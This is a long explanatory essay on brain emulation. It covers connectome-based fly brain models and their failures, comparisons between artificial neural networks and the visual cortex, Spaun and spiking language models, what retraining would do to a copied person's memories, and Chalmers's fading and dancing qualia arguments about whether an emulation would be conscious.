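| DNa01 | Turn | Worked only with background activity, and only on the left |
| DNp09 | Walk forward or freeze | With background activity, reduced leg activity |
| MDN | Walk backward | Reached the legs, but the model can't show direction |
| LC4 alone | Escape | Failed at the planned rate, worked at a higher one |
| Sugar sensors on the legs | Extend the proboscis | Failed |
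| LC16 | Retreat | Failed |
| LC10a | Courtship | Failed, because the rewired network responded too |

Whether a pathway could make its target neuron fire depended largely on how much of the target's input it supplied. Pathways that supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses on an identified neuron could make it fire, while those that supplied 0.03 per cent or less could not. The sugar sensors on the legs supply only 0.02 per cent of MN9's input. The 2 per cent figure is specific to this model and would change if the model used a different strength per synapse.

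Even some of the successful tests produced weak responses. In the original brain model, sugar neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 strongly. With the new map, they had no effect at that rate, and at 200 they made MN9 fire only 1.9 times a second. A likely reason is that the new map's software misses more of the synapses for some types of cell. In that case, the correct synapse strength depends partly on how well a map detects synapses, and modellers may have to set it again for each brain they scan.

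### Electrical synapses and background activity

The clearest failure was at the giant fibre, a neuron that makes a fly jump away from danger. It excites the motor neuron for the jump partly through an electrical synapse. At such a synapse, channels called gap junctions connect the insides of two cells, so the current between them is

I = G(V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>)

where V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are the cells' voltages and G is how easily current passes through the channels. Current can flow in either direction and doesn't have to wait for a spike. Researchers can't identify gap junctions in the images used for these fly connectomes, so the maps leave them out.

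The map contains only 13 chemical synapses from the two giant fibres to the two motor neurons, 8 on one side and 5 on the other. By the earlier calculation, a spike through 8 synapses raises the motor neuron's voltage by about 0.35 millivolts, and it needs 7 to fire. Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand on each side to represent the missing electrical link. The motor neuron began to fire when this connection was as strong as 104 synapses, and at 208 it fired once for every spike in the giant fibre. The added connection repairs the jump pathway, but it works only in one direction and only when the giant fibre spikes. An emulation might need to model electrical synapses themselves in circuits where cells influence each other below the firing threshold.

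The model also lacked background activity. In a walking fly, DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, which turns the fly toward that side. A silent neuron can't fire any less, so in the model DNa02 could only increase the activity of those legs. This met the test's criterion, but it would turn the simulated body the wrong way. Shiu and colleagues had met the same problem with Phantom.

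When the researchers made every neuron fire at random about twice a second, DNa01 and DNa02 lowered the activity of the legs on their own side, as they should, though the effect of DNa02 fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The same random firing weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed its test. Real neurons have different background firing rates, and giving them all the same rate improved some circuits but impaired others.

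### A sense of smell that gave every odour the same code

The model had more trouble with smell. Receptor neurons in a fly's antennae send signals to the antennal lobe. Projection neurons there pass the signals on to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a region that flies need for learning about odours. In a real fly, each odour activates only 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, so different odours activate mostly different cells.

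In the model, each odour activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells. For two odours with no receptors in common, the most active 5 per cent of Kenyon cells overlapped by 90 per cent.

One cause was a wrongly predicted transmitter. The APL neuron, a large cell on each side of the brain, normally releases GABA, which inhibits Kenyon cells and keeps their response sparse. The software predicted acetylcholine instead, so in the model the neuron excited them. Minnick and colleagues left this error in for their main tests, because they wanted to test the connectome with the transmitters the software had predicted, and corrected it in a separate run.

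| Version of the model | Kenyon cells active |
|---|---|
| As read from the connectome | 68% |
| APL neuron made inhibitory | 42% |
| Every transmitter corrected where experiments have identified it | 42% |
| Output of excitatory local neurons scaled to 0.15 | 6% |
| All local neurons made inhibitory | 1.4% |
| Real fly | 5–10% |

The main cause was a group of 105 excitatory local neurons in the antennal lobe. They excite the projection neurons, which excite them in return. Once started, this loop kept itself going, and 67 per cent of the Kenyon cells went on firing after all input from the antennae had stopped. In a real fly, these local neurons excite projection neurons largely through electrical synapses, and inhibition between odour channels is stronger than excitation. The model had no electrical synapses and treated the cells' chemical synapses as if they worked at full strength.

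Scaling those synapses to 0.15 of their original strength brought the response into the normal range. The researchers had set that range before trying different scaling factors, but they chose the factor to match recordings from flies. So this version has been tuned, but only with a single number, which corrected the output of all 105 cells.

### Trained legs and the virtual fly from Eon

An animal's movements change what it senses, so several groups have connected these models to simulated bodies. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain.

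Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a virtual fly built from existing parts. The brain is the LIF model of Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a physics model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and calculates the brain's response. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. For example, one type sets forward speed and two others steer.

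Those neurons move the legs indirectly, by adjusting controllers that engineers had trained to imitate the movements of real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon's uses only a few, and the team set by hand how strongly each affects the body. Signals from the eyes reach the brain model but so far have little influence on what the fly does.

Eon also says that its virtual fly largely lacks internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes. A real fly's response to sugar, for example, depends on how hungry it is. The company concludes that its results do not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. On this evidence, the virtual fly is a simulation of a few behaviours, driven partly by an emulation of some feeding and grooming circuits.

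Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk can be misleading. They connected a network based on a roundworm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them. The body walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the walking must have come from the training and the body. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, makes a similar criticism of Eon's fly, whose built-in gait could turn even a noisy signal into a step.

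Training the brain model itself raises the same difficulty. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a network wired like the fly's connectome to control a body. This shows that a network with that wiring can learn to walk, but not that the wiring would produce walking without training. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined popular demonstrations in which fly connectomes seemed to play video games. The simulated fly in the Beat Saber demonstration had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of visual input.

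### An untrained brain that finds odours

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by connecting their network to the NeuroMechFly body with fixed rules and no training. They put 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random input and starting conditions, through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources behind walls.

| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
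| Rewired network | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Recorded leg commands replayed | 2% |

In the replay test, the researchers recorded the leg commands from a successful run and played them back to a fly that started facing 30 degrees away from the original direction. The replayed commands didn't respond to what the fly sensed, and it nearly always missed the target. When the network was in control, the fly did as well from the rotated start as from the normal one, so it needed sensory feedback to correct its course.

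The wiring's contribution is harder to judge because the fixed rules produce much of the behavior. Every 50 milliseconds, the first rule sets the firing of the smell receptors on each side and of neurons that detect approaching objects. The second turns the network's activity into movement. The body model supplies the rhythm and reflexes of walking, and the network's leg motor neurons adjust only step size.

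The rule for turning towards an odour uses the difference in odour between the left and right sides, measured directly in the arena. Call this e, which runs from −1 to 1. The network supplies only v, the balance between output neurons of the mushroom body that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. When v is positive, the rule multiplies the steps on the side with the stronger odour by

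1 − 0.8|e|v

The result can't go below 0.3. The measured wiring gave an average v of 1.41. With e at 0.5, the steps on that side shrank to 44 per cent of normal size, and the fly turned sharply towards the odour. In the rewired network, v was 0.11, so the steps shrank to 96 per cent at the same e and the fly hardly turned.

The network determined whether and how strongly the fly approached, but the rule determined which way it turned. The researchers showed this by fixing v at 1.44 in an arena with three sources. A fly with no mushroom body then reached all three, and the rewired fly reached 2.55 on average. One constant could therefore replace the mushroom body in this task. The difference between 95 and 18 per cent is good evidence that the real wiring carries a strong approach signal through several layers of neurons, but it doesn't show that the network can locate an odour.

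The researchers switched off all the turning rules and activated single descending neurons, with mixed results. With some smell-receptor input for background activity, activating either the left or the right DNa01 neuron turned the simulated fly in the correct direction. Activating either DNa02 neuron alone had no clear effect in the main test, and activating both made the simulated fly speed up, whereas real flies slow down.

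After the researchers removed 20 per cent of the neurons at random, the fly still reached 2.5 of the three sources on average, but after they removed half, it reached only 0.3. Removing just the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses stopped it from reaching any source, mainly because its legs almost stopped receiving signals.

### Learning to avoid an odour

A fly can learn to avoid an odour paired with a shock. Dopamine weakens the synapses between the Kenyon cells that respond to the odour and the output neurons that promote approach. Minnick and colleagues modelled this with a rule that works like the three-factor rule but only weakens synapses. Its eligibility trace records only the Kenyon cell's spikes and has a time constant of 200 milliseconds. In place of dopamine, the researchers switched on a punishment signal themselves, rather than having the model's dopamine neurons produce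 it.

Before training, all 20 flies walked to the odour. After six training episodes of six seconds each, v had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of the flies reached the odour. But flies punished without the odour also learned to avoid it, because most of their Kenyon cells fired all the time, so the flies had not learned that this odour predicted punishment.

With the local neurons corrected, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour. Flies punished with the odour then avoided it, while flies punished without it still walked towards it. The excessive activity in the antennal lobe had therefore done little harm when the fly only had to approach an odour, but it had prevented the fly from learning to associate the odour with punishment.

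In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) tested such learning in more detail with the FlyWire brain. The table gives the main parts that Asis lists as coming from neither the connectome nor the original model.

| Part added or changed by hand | Reason |
|---|---|
| Connections with fewer than 5 synapses left out | A choice that turned out to affect some results |
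| Output of 44 excitatory local neurons changed to inhibitory | Without this, all odours produced nearly the same response |
| Connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells made 8 times stronger | After the previous change, only 0.7% of Kenyon cells responded |
| Odours delivered by activating one type of receptor neuron | Stands in for a real smell |
| Twelve dopamine neurons activated as punishment | The model can't sense pain or shock |
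| Output neurons labelled "approach" or "avoid" | Punishment weakens only the synapses onto approach neurons |
| Learning rule, speed of learning and limits on synaptic strength | The original model can't learn |
| Links between brain and body | Stand in for the nose and nerve cord |

With these in place, 30 pairings of an odour with punishment reduced the approach neurons' response to it from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. The overall shift towards avoidance was about eight times larger for this odour than for a second odour presented without punishment. When Asis then trained the same brain on the second odour, the brain learned it 85.5 per cent as strongly as an untrained brain did and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first.

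Unlearning required a more detailed rule. When dopamine could only weaken synapses, the simulated fly got stuck after one cycle. Asis then used a rule based on experiments in flies, in which dopamine that arrives before the odour strengthens the synapses. With this rule, the simulated fly learned to slow down near the odour and then returned to nearly its original speed, four times in a row. The order of the odour and the dopamine therefore mattered, and the average dopamine level alone would not have captured it.

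These results support the idea that real wiring can keep odours separate enough for learning, but only after corrections. Minnick and Asis both had to repair the antennal lobe, one by weakening its excitatory cells and the other by reversing their effect. Both repairs produced useful learning, so we can't tell from success at the task which is closer to a real fly. When Asis made the connections to Kenyon cells 6 times stronger instead of 8, the learned change was about half as large. Including connections with fewer than 5 synapses more than doubled the learned change and reversed the finding that training on the second odour weakens the memory of the first.

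The model could not learn from rewards because none of its 307 reward-related dopamine neurons fired in response to sugar. Christie and colleagues reported that most of these neurons respond if each synapse is about 40 per cent stronger, but when Asis tried this, at most 17 did. The synapse strength that Shiu and colleagues set using the feeding reflex may be too low for this pathway, or the dopamine neurons may need something else that the model lacks.

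## Recognition and reasoning in networks of simplified units

The fly models keep a real brain's wiring and leave out most of what happens inside its cells. Most AI systems don't copy the wiring either. Engineers choose a convenient layout of very simple units, and training sets the strength of the connections. These networks show what is possible with almost no biological detail, but a copied brain might need more.

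### The artificial unit and its history

An artificial unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the total:

y = f(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + b)

The constant b acts as a threshold. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the weights are 2 and −1 and b is −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 4, while inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −2 and so an output of zero. The function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

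Each unit's output is one number, roughly comparable to a firing rate. The unit has no spikes, voltage or adaptive threshold, so its past activity doesn't affect its response. Nothing in it corresponds to neuromodulators, glia or a body.

Simplified units go back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron that outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Networks of these neurons could carry out the operations of formal logic, but someone had to choose the connections by hand. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, could learn its connections using a simple rule that raised or lowered the weights of the active inputs after each mistake.

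Like a single point neuron, a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't compute exclusive-or. Adding a layer solves this. Let u = f(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) and v = f(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), and let the output be u − 2v. With one input on, the output is 1 − 0 = 1. With both on, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

Kunihiko Fukushima based the layout of his Neocognitron (1980) on the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in cats that respond to an edge in one place and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Fukushima alternated layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell, so that each stage detected larger patterns than the last and tolerated larger shifts in their position.

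Convolutional networks still use a similar layout. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained them with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error, then shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In 2012 a much larger network of this type, AlexNet, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning (training networks with many layers) soon became the dominant approach in the field.

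### Networks that come to resemble the visual system

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues compared such networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques, an area that helps them recognise objects. They showed the same images to the monkeys and the networks. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted sum of the units' outputs to its responses, then tested the prediction on new images. Networks that were better at recognising objects tended to predict the neurons' responses better. The best one accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained, although nobody had trained the network itself on brain data.

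Early layers best predict early visual areas, and late layers best predict IT. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes this correspondence as coarse. In one network tested in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, a middle layer best predicted V4, an intermediate area, with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.95. A later layer best predicted IT, at 0.88.

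More training increases the resemblance only up to a point. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared over 600 vision networks with eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans. The scores followed a curve of the form

S = E − A(X + 10<sup>λ</sup>)<sup>−α</sup>

where S is the score, X is the number of training images, the size of the network or the computation used in training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As X grows, S approaches E and stops there. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in a large X would halve the remaining gap to E. Adding training images helped more than making the networks larger.

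A brain-like design helped mainly when training was short. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops modelled on the visual system, scored well after very little training. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare each patch with all the others, are not wired like the visual cortex, and they scored poorly at that stage. With enough training, transformers could overtake CORnet-S, and many different designs ended up with similar scores.

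Gokce and colleagues raised the scores further by also training the networks on brain recordings. But the largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sums that link the units to the neurons. The score therefore depends on both the network and how well researchers can fit these sums.

The resemblance between these networks and the brain fails in some surprising places. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) tested whether images that produce similar activity in a small network also produce similar activity in the brain. An untrained network with random weights matched the first visual area of the human cortex, V1, better than a network trained with backpropagation did, though its correlation was only 0.076. In higher areas, the networks that best matched human brains were not reliably the ones that best matched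 macaque brains. Part of this difference came from using different images for the two species. A larger network matched the inferior temporal cortex, one of the higher areas, better than the small networks did.

The match between layers and areas also depends on what a network learns to do. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V1 and V4 normally match different layers, but they matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges or solve jigsaws. But a network can resemble the visual system without being trained on recognition. The network in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* learned only to predict its next input, and its units came to respond like cells in several visual areas, including some that detect motion.

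These results are good evidence that the demands of a task partly determine how any system performing it represents images, whether the system is made of cells or artificial units. They don't show that the networks emulate the brain, because the comparisons don't test whether the networks' internal steps match the brain's.

### Spaun and its eight tasks

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) describes Spaun, a model that switches between eight tasks, whereas vision networks usually perform one. Spaun has 2.5 million LIF neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. It receives images of digits and other characters, each shown for 150 milliseconds, and writes its answers with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. An "A" followed by a number specifies the task.

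| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy drawing | Reproduce a digit in the same handwriting | Copies features of the original's style |
| Recognition | Name a handwritten digit | 94% correct, against about 98% for people |
| Gambling | Find which of three choices pays best as the odds change | Adapts its choices to the rewards |
| List memory | Repeat a list of digits | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's expected range |
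| Counting | Count on from a starting number | Reaction times like those of people |
| Questions | Say what is at a position in a list, or where a digit is | Gives a new prediction about human behaviour |
| Finding a rule | Work out a pattern from examples and apply it | Solves a task that was hard for earlier neural models |
| Reasoning | Complete patterns such as 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% after adjustment, against 89% for people |

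The reasoning task resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common reasoning test, but the human figure comes from only the 5 of its 36 problems that need just this kind of rule.

One part of the model compresses each image into a pattern of activity, and another expands a pattern into commands for the arm. A working memory stores lists, and other groups of neurons translate patterns, compare them and evaluate rewards. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, controls which part sends information to which.

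The working memory shows how simple neurons can hold a structured list. Spaun represents each digit and each position as a list of numbers. To store a 2 in first place and a 7 in second, it forms

M = TWO ⊗ P1 + SEVEN ⊗ P2

The operation ⊗, called circular convolution, combines two lists of numbers, a and b, into a new list of the same length. The k-th number in the new list is the sum of a<sub>j</sub>b<sub>k−j</sub> over all j, with the positions wrapping round at the end. Combining M with an approximate inverse of P2 gives back SEVEN plus some noise from the other item. Remembering more items adds more noise. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items best.

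Spaun's designers built in most of this by choosing what each group of neurons would do and calculating connections to match. The connections change only during the gambling task, when a dopamine signal controls the learning. So even Spaun includes one neuromodulator, as well as realistic speeds for different neurotransmitters. It can't learn a completely new task, move its eyes or process much except digits.

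Eliasmith and colleagues showed that LIF neurons can support memory, simple reasoning and flexible control in a single system. But this is weak evidence about copied brains, because the designers fitted the connections to the model's own neurons. The same is true of the later BioSpaun.

### Language models with spikes

Large language models, which learn to predict text, use much the same units as vision networks, plus a mechanism called attention. For each word, attention calculates how much information to take from every earlier word, so the effective connection between two words depends on the text. A brain might use neuromodulators or fast-changing synapses for something similar, so a network that leaves out biological parts may still do the kind of work they do.

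Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, converted a conventional language model, Qwen2.5-7B, into one that can run on spikes. They replaced full attention with cheaper versions. One of these keeps a running memory S, which it updates at each word:

S<sub>new</sub> = g × S<sub>old</sub> + contribution of the new word

The factor g depends on the current input and controls how quickly old information fades. The slow state variable S gives the model a memory, much as adaptive thresholds did in the spiking networks described earlier.

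The spikes come from a separate step. Pan and colleagues give the units an "adaptive threshold", but it works differently from the one in a real neuron. If x is the set of current inputs, the threshold and the number of spikes are

V = (average size of x)/k

s = x/V, rounded to the nearest whole number

where k is a constant that controls how many spikes the units produce. Suppose the inputs are 0.3, −0.9, 2.4 and 0.4. Their average size is 1, so if k is 2 the threshold is 0.5, and the spike counts are 1, −2, 5 and 1. Multiplying by the threshold again gives 0.5, −1, 2.5 and 0.5, which are the original numbers with some rounding. The threshold depends on what many units are doing now, not on how much one unit has fired before. The voltage doesn't leak, and a unit can produce negative spikes, which no neuron does.

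The researchers dropped the leak and the fixed threshold because these make large networks harder to train. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, give a similar reason for leaving out detailed ion channels. Their newer model is based on Qwen3-4B and keeps more than 95 per cent of that model's average score on general tests. The spiking step lowers performance by 0.69 per cent.

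These models mainly show that a language model can send its signals as small whole numbers, which could save energy on special chips. They provide little evidence on whether networks of real LIF neurons could learn language, because nearly all of their ability comes from a conventional model.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The strongest conventional models now do some kinds of reasoning better than any person. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts it among dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved within a few months.

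In October OpenAI released a model's results on 372 open problems from almost every broad area of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. A computer has checked the complete proof for 42 per cent of the results. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions. It attempted about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of ordinary computing time on each result.

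The same systems can do many other kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The model can also fill in forms, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task.

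These networks are less reliable at open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average in the October round. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

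Networks of simplified units can recognise objects, use language and prove difficult theorems without cells, neuromodulators, glia or a living body. Whether they are conscious is a separate question. Some of the brain's biological detail may still help it learn from far less data. The language model Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years, tens of thousands of times fewer.

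### Trained networks and copied brains

The fact that simple units can do all this doesn't show that a brain copied into simple units would work. Training adjusts an artificial network's weights until they work with its own units, whereas a brain's synapses developed alongside real neurons, with their dendrites, thresholds and chemistry. Copying those synapses into simple units would combine parts that neither training nor evolution has fitted to each other.

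The two-branch neuron from earlier shows how a point neuron can fail to reproduce a cell's behavior even when every synaptic strength is correct. Suppose inputs A and B lie on one branch and C and D on another. Each input has a strength of 4, and the neuron fires when its total input reaches 15. When both inputs on a branch are active, NMDA receptors double their combined effect, so A and B together give 16 and the neuron fires. A and C give only 8, so it doesn't. A point neuron with the same strengths gets 8 from either pair and fires for neither.

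Errors like this could also build up through a network. If each of ten stages in a chain responds 10 per cent too weakly, and nothing corrects the error, the final signal is only 35 per cent of what it should be (0.9<sup>10</sup>). In a trained network, training would have adjusted the weights to compensate.

The fly models provide more relevant evidence because they connect simple units with copied wiring and use little or no training. This often worked for feeding and grooming, but not for smell or motion detection. Copying can therefore work without much cellular detail in some circuits, but we can't infer which ones from the success of AI.

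SpikingBrain is a useful comparison because its makers changed parts of a trained network. Turning the network's signals into spikes barely altered what each unit passed on. Adjusting the 7-billion-parameter model took only 128 samples of text and about an hour and a half on one processor, and its average score fell from 70.0 to 68.8 per cent. Changing the attention mechanism altered the calculation itself, and the team had to retrain all the weights on about 150 billion tokens. Even then, the score on one broad test of knowledge fell from 74.2 to 65.8 per cent.

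The brain may be similar in this respect. If a simpler cell gives nearly the same output as the real one for every input it normally receives, one can probably copy the synapses with a few small adjustments. If it responds differently, the synapses may need to change too.

### What retraining would do to a copied person

A modeller could also retrain an emulation, by copying the brain into simple units and then adjusting the connections until it could see, speak and reason. The AI results support this approach quite strongly when the aim is general ability, because training has found good weights for simple units many times, even from a random start.

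For the same reason, an emulation's ability to perform well would be poor evidence that the person had survived. If training can produce a capable network from random weights, it can also produce one from a badly damaged copy of a brain. That network might speak fluently and solve problems but have lost the memories the copy was meant to preserve.

Retraining can also destroy memories that the copying had preserved. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. It quickly lost the old sums as it learned the new ones. Training protects only what is tested, so if nobody knows about a childhood holiday, no exercise will check whether the emulation still remembers it, and the synapses that stored the memory may change as training improves something else.

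A modeller could instead train the emulation to match recordings of the person's own brain. This is better, but recordings contain limited information. Recording whether each of a million neurons fired in every millisecond for an hour would yield 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> yes-or-no values, while the brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. That is fewer than four values for every hundred synapses, and many of those values would be redundant. Many different adjustments would therefore fit the recordings equally well, and most would affect the unrecorded memories differently.

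The best approach is probably to change the synapses as little as possible. Lappalainen's team did something similar with the fly's visual system, training only properties shared by all the cells or connections of a given type. A human brain with 3,000 types of cell would need at most 9 million corrections, one for each ordered pair of types. A correction that doubles the strength of every synapse from one type to another preserves their relative strengths. Much of what the person learned may be stored in those relative strengths, so this should be far safer than retraining each synapse separately.

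But it can't repair the two-branch neuron. Doubling all four strengths to 8 makes A and B add up to 16, as they should, but A and C also add up to 16, so the neuron fires when it should be silent. The modeller has to improve the unit instead. An ELM neuron, for example, can learn from recordings or a detailed model how one type of cell responds, including the effects of neighbouring synapses. This training happens before anyone loads a particular person's synapses, and it doesn't have to alter them.

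Some change after copying may still be acceptable. People relearn skills after a stroke, and nobody thinks the practice turns them into someone else. A copied person who spent a few months learning to use a new body would be in much the same position. But if engineers had to adjust most of the synapses in the cortex before the emulation could hold a conversation, the result might be a working mind that knew a great deal about the original person from letters and photographs but remembered very little of that person's life.

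## Whether the same function guarantees consciousness

An emulation could reason as well as the original person and keep their memories, yet feel nothing. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Nobody can measure qualia directly in someone else's brain, so the debate about which biological details qualia require relies heavily on thought experiments.

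### Functionalism and the question of grain

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not on what it is made of. It appeals to many philosophers because very different bodies seem able to have the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, many have held that a wide variety of physical states could be the same pain. Computational functionalism goes further and holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, which would mean that a digital emulation could be conscious.

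A system's function depends on how finely one describes it. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. As with emulation, this leaves the level of detail open, since one could describe a brain as two hemispheres, billions of neurons or a vast number of molecules.

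Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same organisation, described in enough detail to determine how each would behave in any situation. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough and that a coarser one might be. But a description that lists only connections and synaptic strengths almost certainly isn't, since dopamine and astrocytes can change an animal's behaviour while its wiring stays the same.

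In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional copy makes sense. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the copy is doing something slightly different. On this view, a copy can only be more or less similar to the original, and its experience may differ slightly too.

### Fading and dancing qualia

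Chalmers defends the principle with two arguments against the view that a silicon copy of a brain might lack experience or have different experiences. Suppose surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. Then they replace its neighbour, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. The person goes on talking and acting as before. If the final brain has no experiences, they must have disappeared during the replacement.

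Experience might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, because no known basic law of nature contains such a jump. Otherwise, experience fades. Someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might watch a basketball game and see faint pink uniforms where he once would have seen bright red ones. Joe would still say the uniforms were bright red, and believe it. He would be alert and rational but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.

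When a person's experience fades in ordinary cases, such as falling asleep, their abilities fade too. Chalmers therefore thinks it more likely that Joe's experiences don't fade, which would mean the silicon brain is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises they are going blind but hears their own voice say that everything looks normal. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not form this new belief, because the remaining neurons and the chips together do just what the original neurons did.

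The first argument leaves open whether the silicon brain would see blue where the person saw red. In the second, Chalmers divides the replacement into steps of a tenth of the brain each. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience noticeably. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the living one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue. But both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds these "dancing" qualia even harder to believe in than fading ones.

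Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a person's experience could change without the person noticing. If the parts of the brain that monitor experience receive the same signals whether or not it changes, one would expect them to miss the change. The philosopher Ned Block complains that arguments like Chalmers's assume what they set out to prove, and Godfrey-Smith largely agrees.

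Chalmers answers part of this well by pointing out that the molecules in a living brain change all the time. If such physical changes could alter experience without our noticing, everyone's experience might be changing in this way now. A critic can reply that replacing a molecule with another of the same kind leaves the biological process intact, whereas replacing a cell with a chip doesn't. The arguments don't prove that an exact functional copy would be conscious, and Chalmers doesn't say they do. But anyone who denies that the copy would be conscious has to accept that rational people could be badly wrong about their own experience.

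### Replacing neurons but leaving out the chemistry

Both arguments require the replacements to do everything the originals did that affects behaviour. Chalmers mentions glia only in passing, saying that if they matter, surgeons would replace them too. Many simplified emulations leave glia out.

Suppose each chip copies how its neuron responds to synapses but ignores the chemical adenosine. In zebrafish, astroglia respond to failed effort, and adenosine then makes the fish give up. Imagine that people have a similar system, in which 100 neurons keep a person working at a frustrating task. Each neuron normally fires 10 times a second, but adenosine cuts this to 4. The person gives up if the group's total falls below 600 spikes a second.

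With *n* neurons replaced, the total after a long struggle is

10n + 4(100 − n) = 400 + 6n

The total is 400 with no chips and 598 with 33, and in both cases the person gives up. The 34th chip raises it to 604, and the person carries on. The numbers are invented, but any replacement that ignores a signal affecting behaviour will cause a change like this if surgeons replace enough cells.

The argument stops applying long before the 34th chip. With 33 chips, the person would already respond differently to a slightly weaker dose of adenosine, so the brain's organisation has changed. If the feeling of tiredness also fades, the person need not be mistaken about their experience, as Joe is, because they may correctly say that they no longer feel tired.

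Chalmers's argument doesn't cover a brain that works differently, so it leaves open whether the simplified emulation would have the same experiences, different ones or none.

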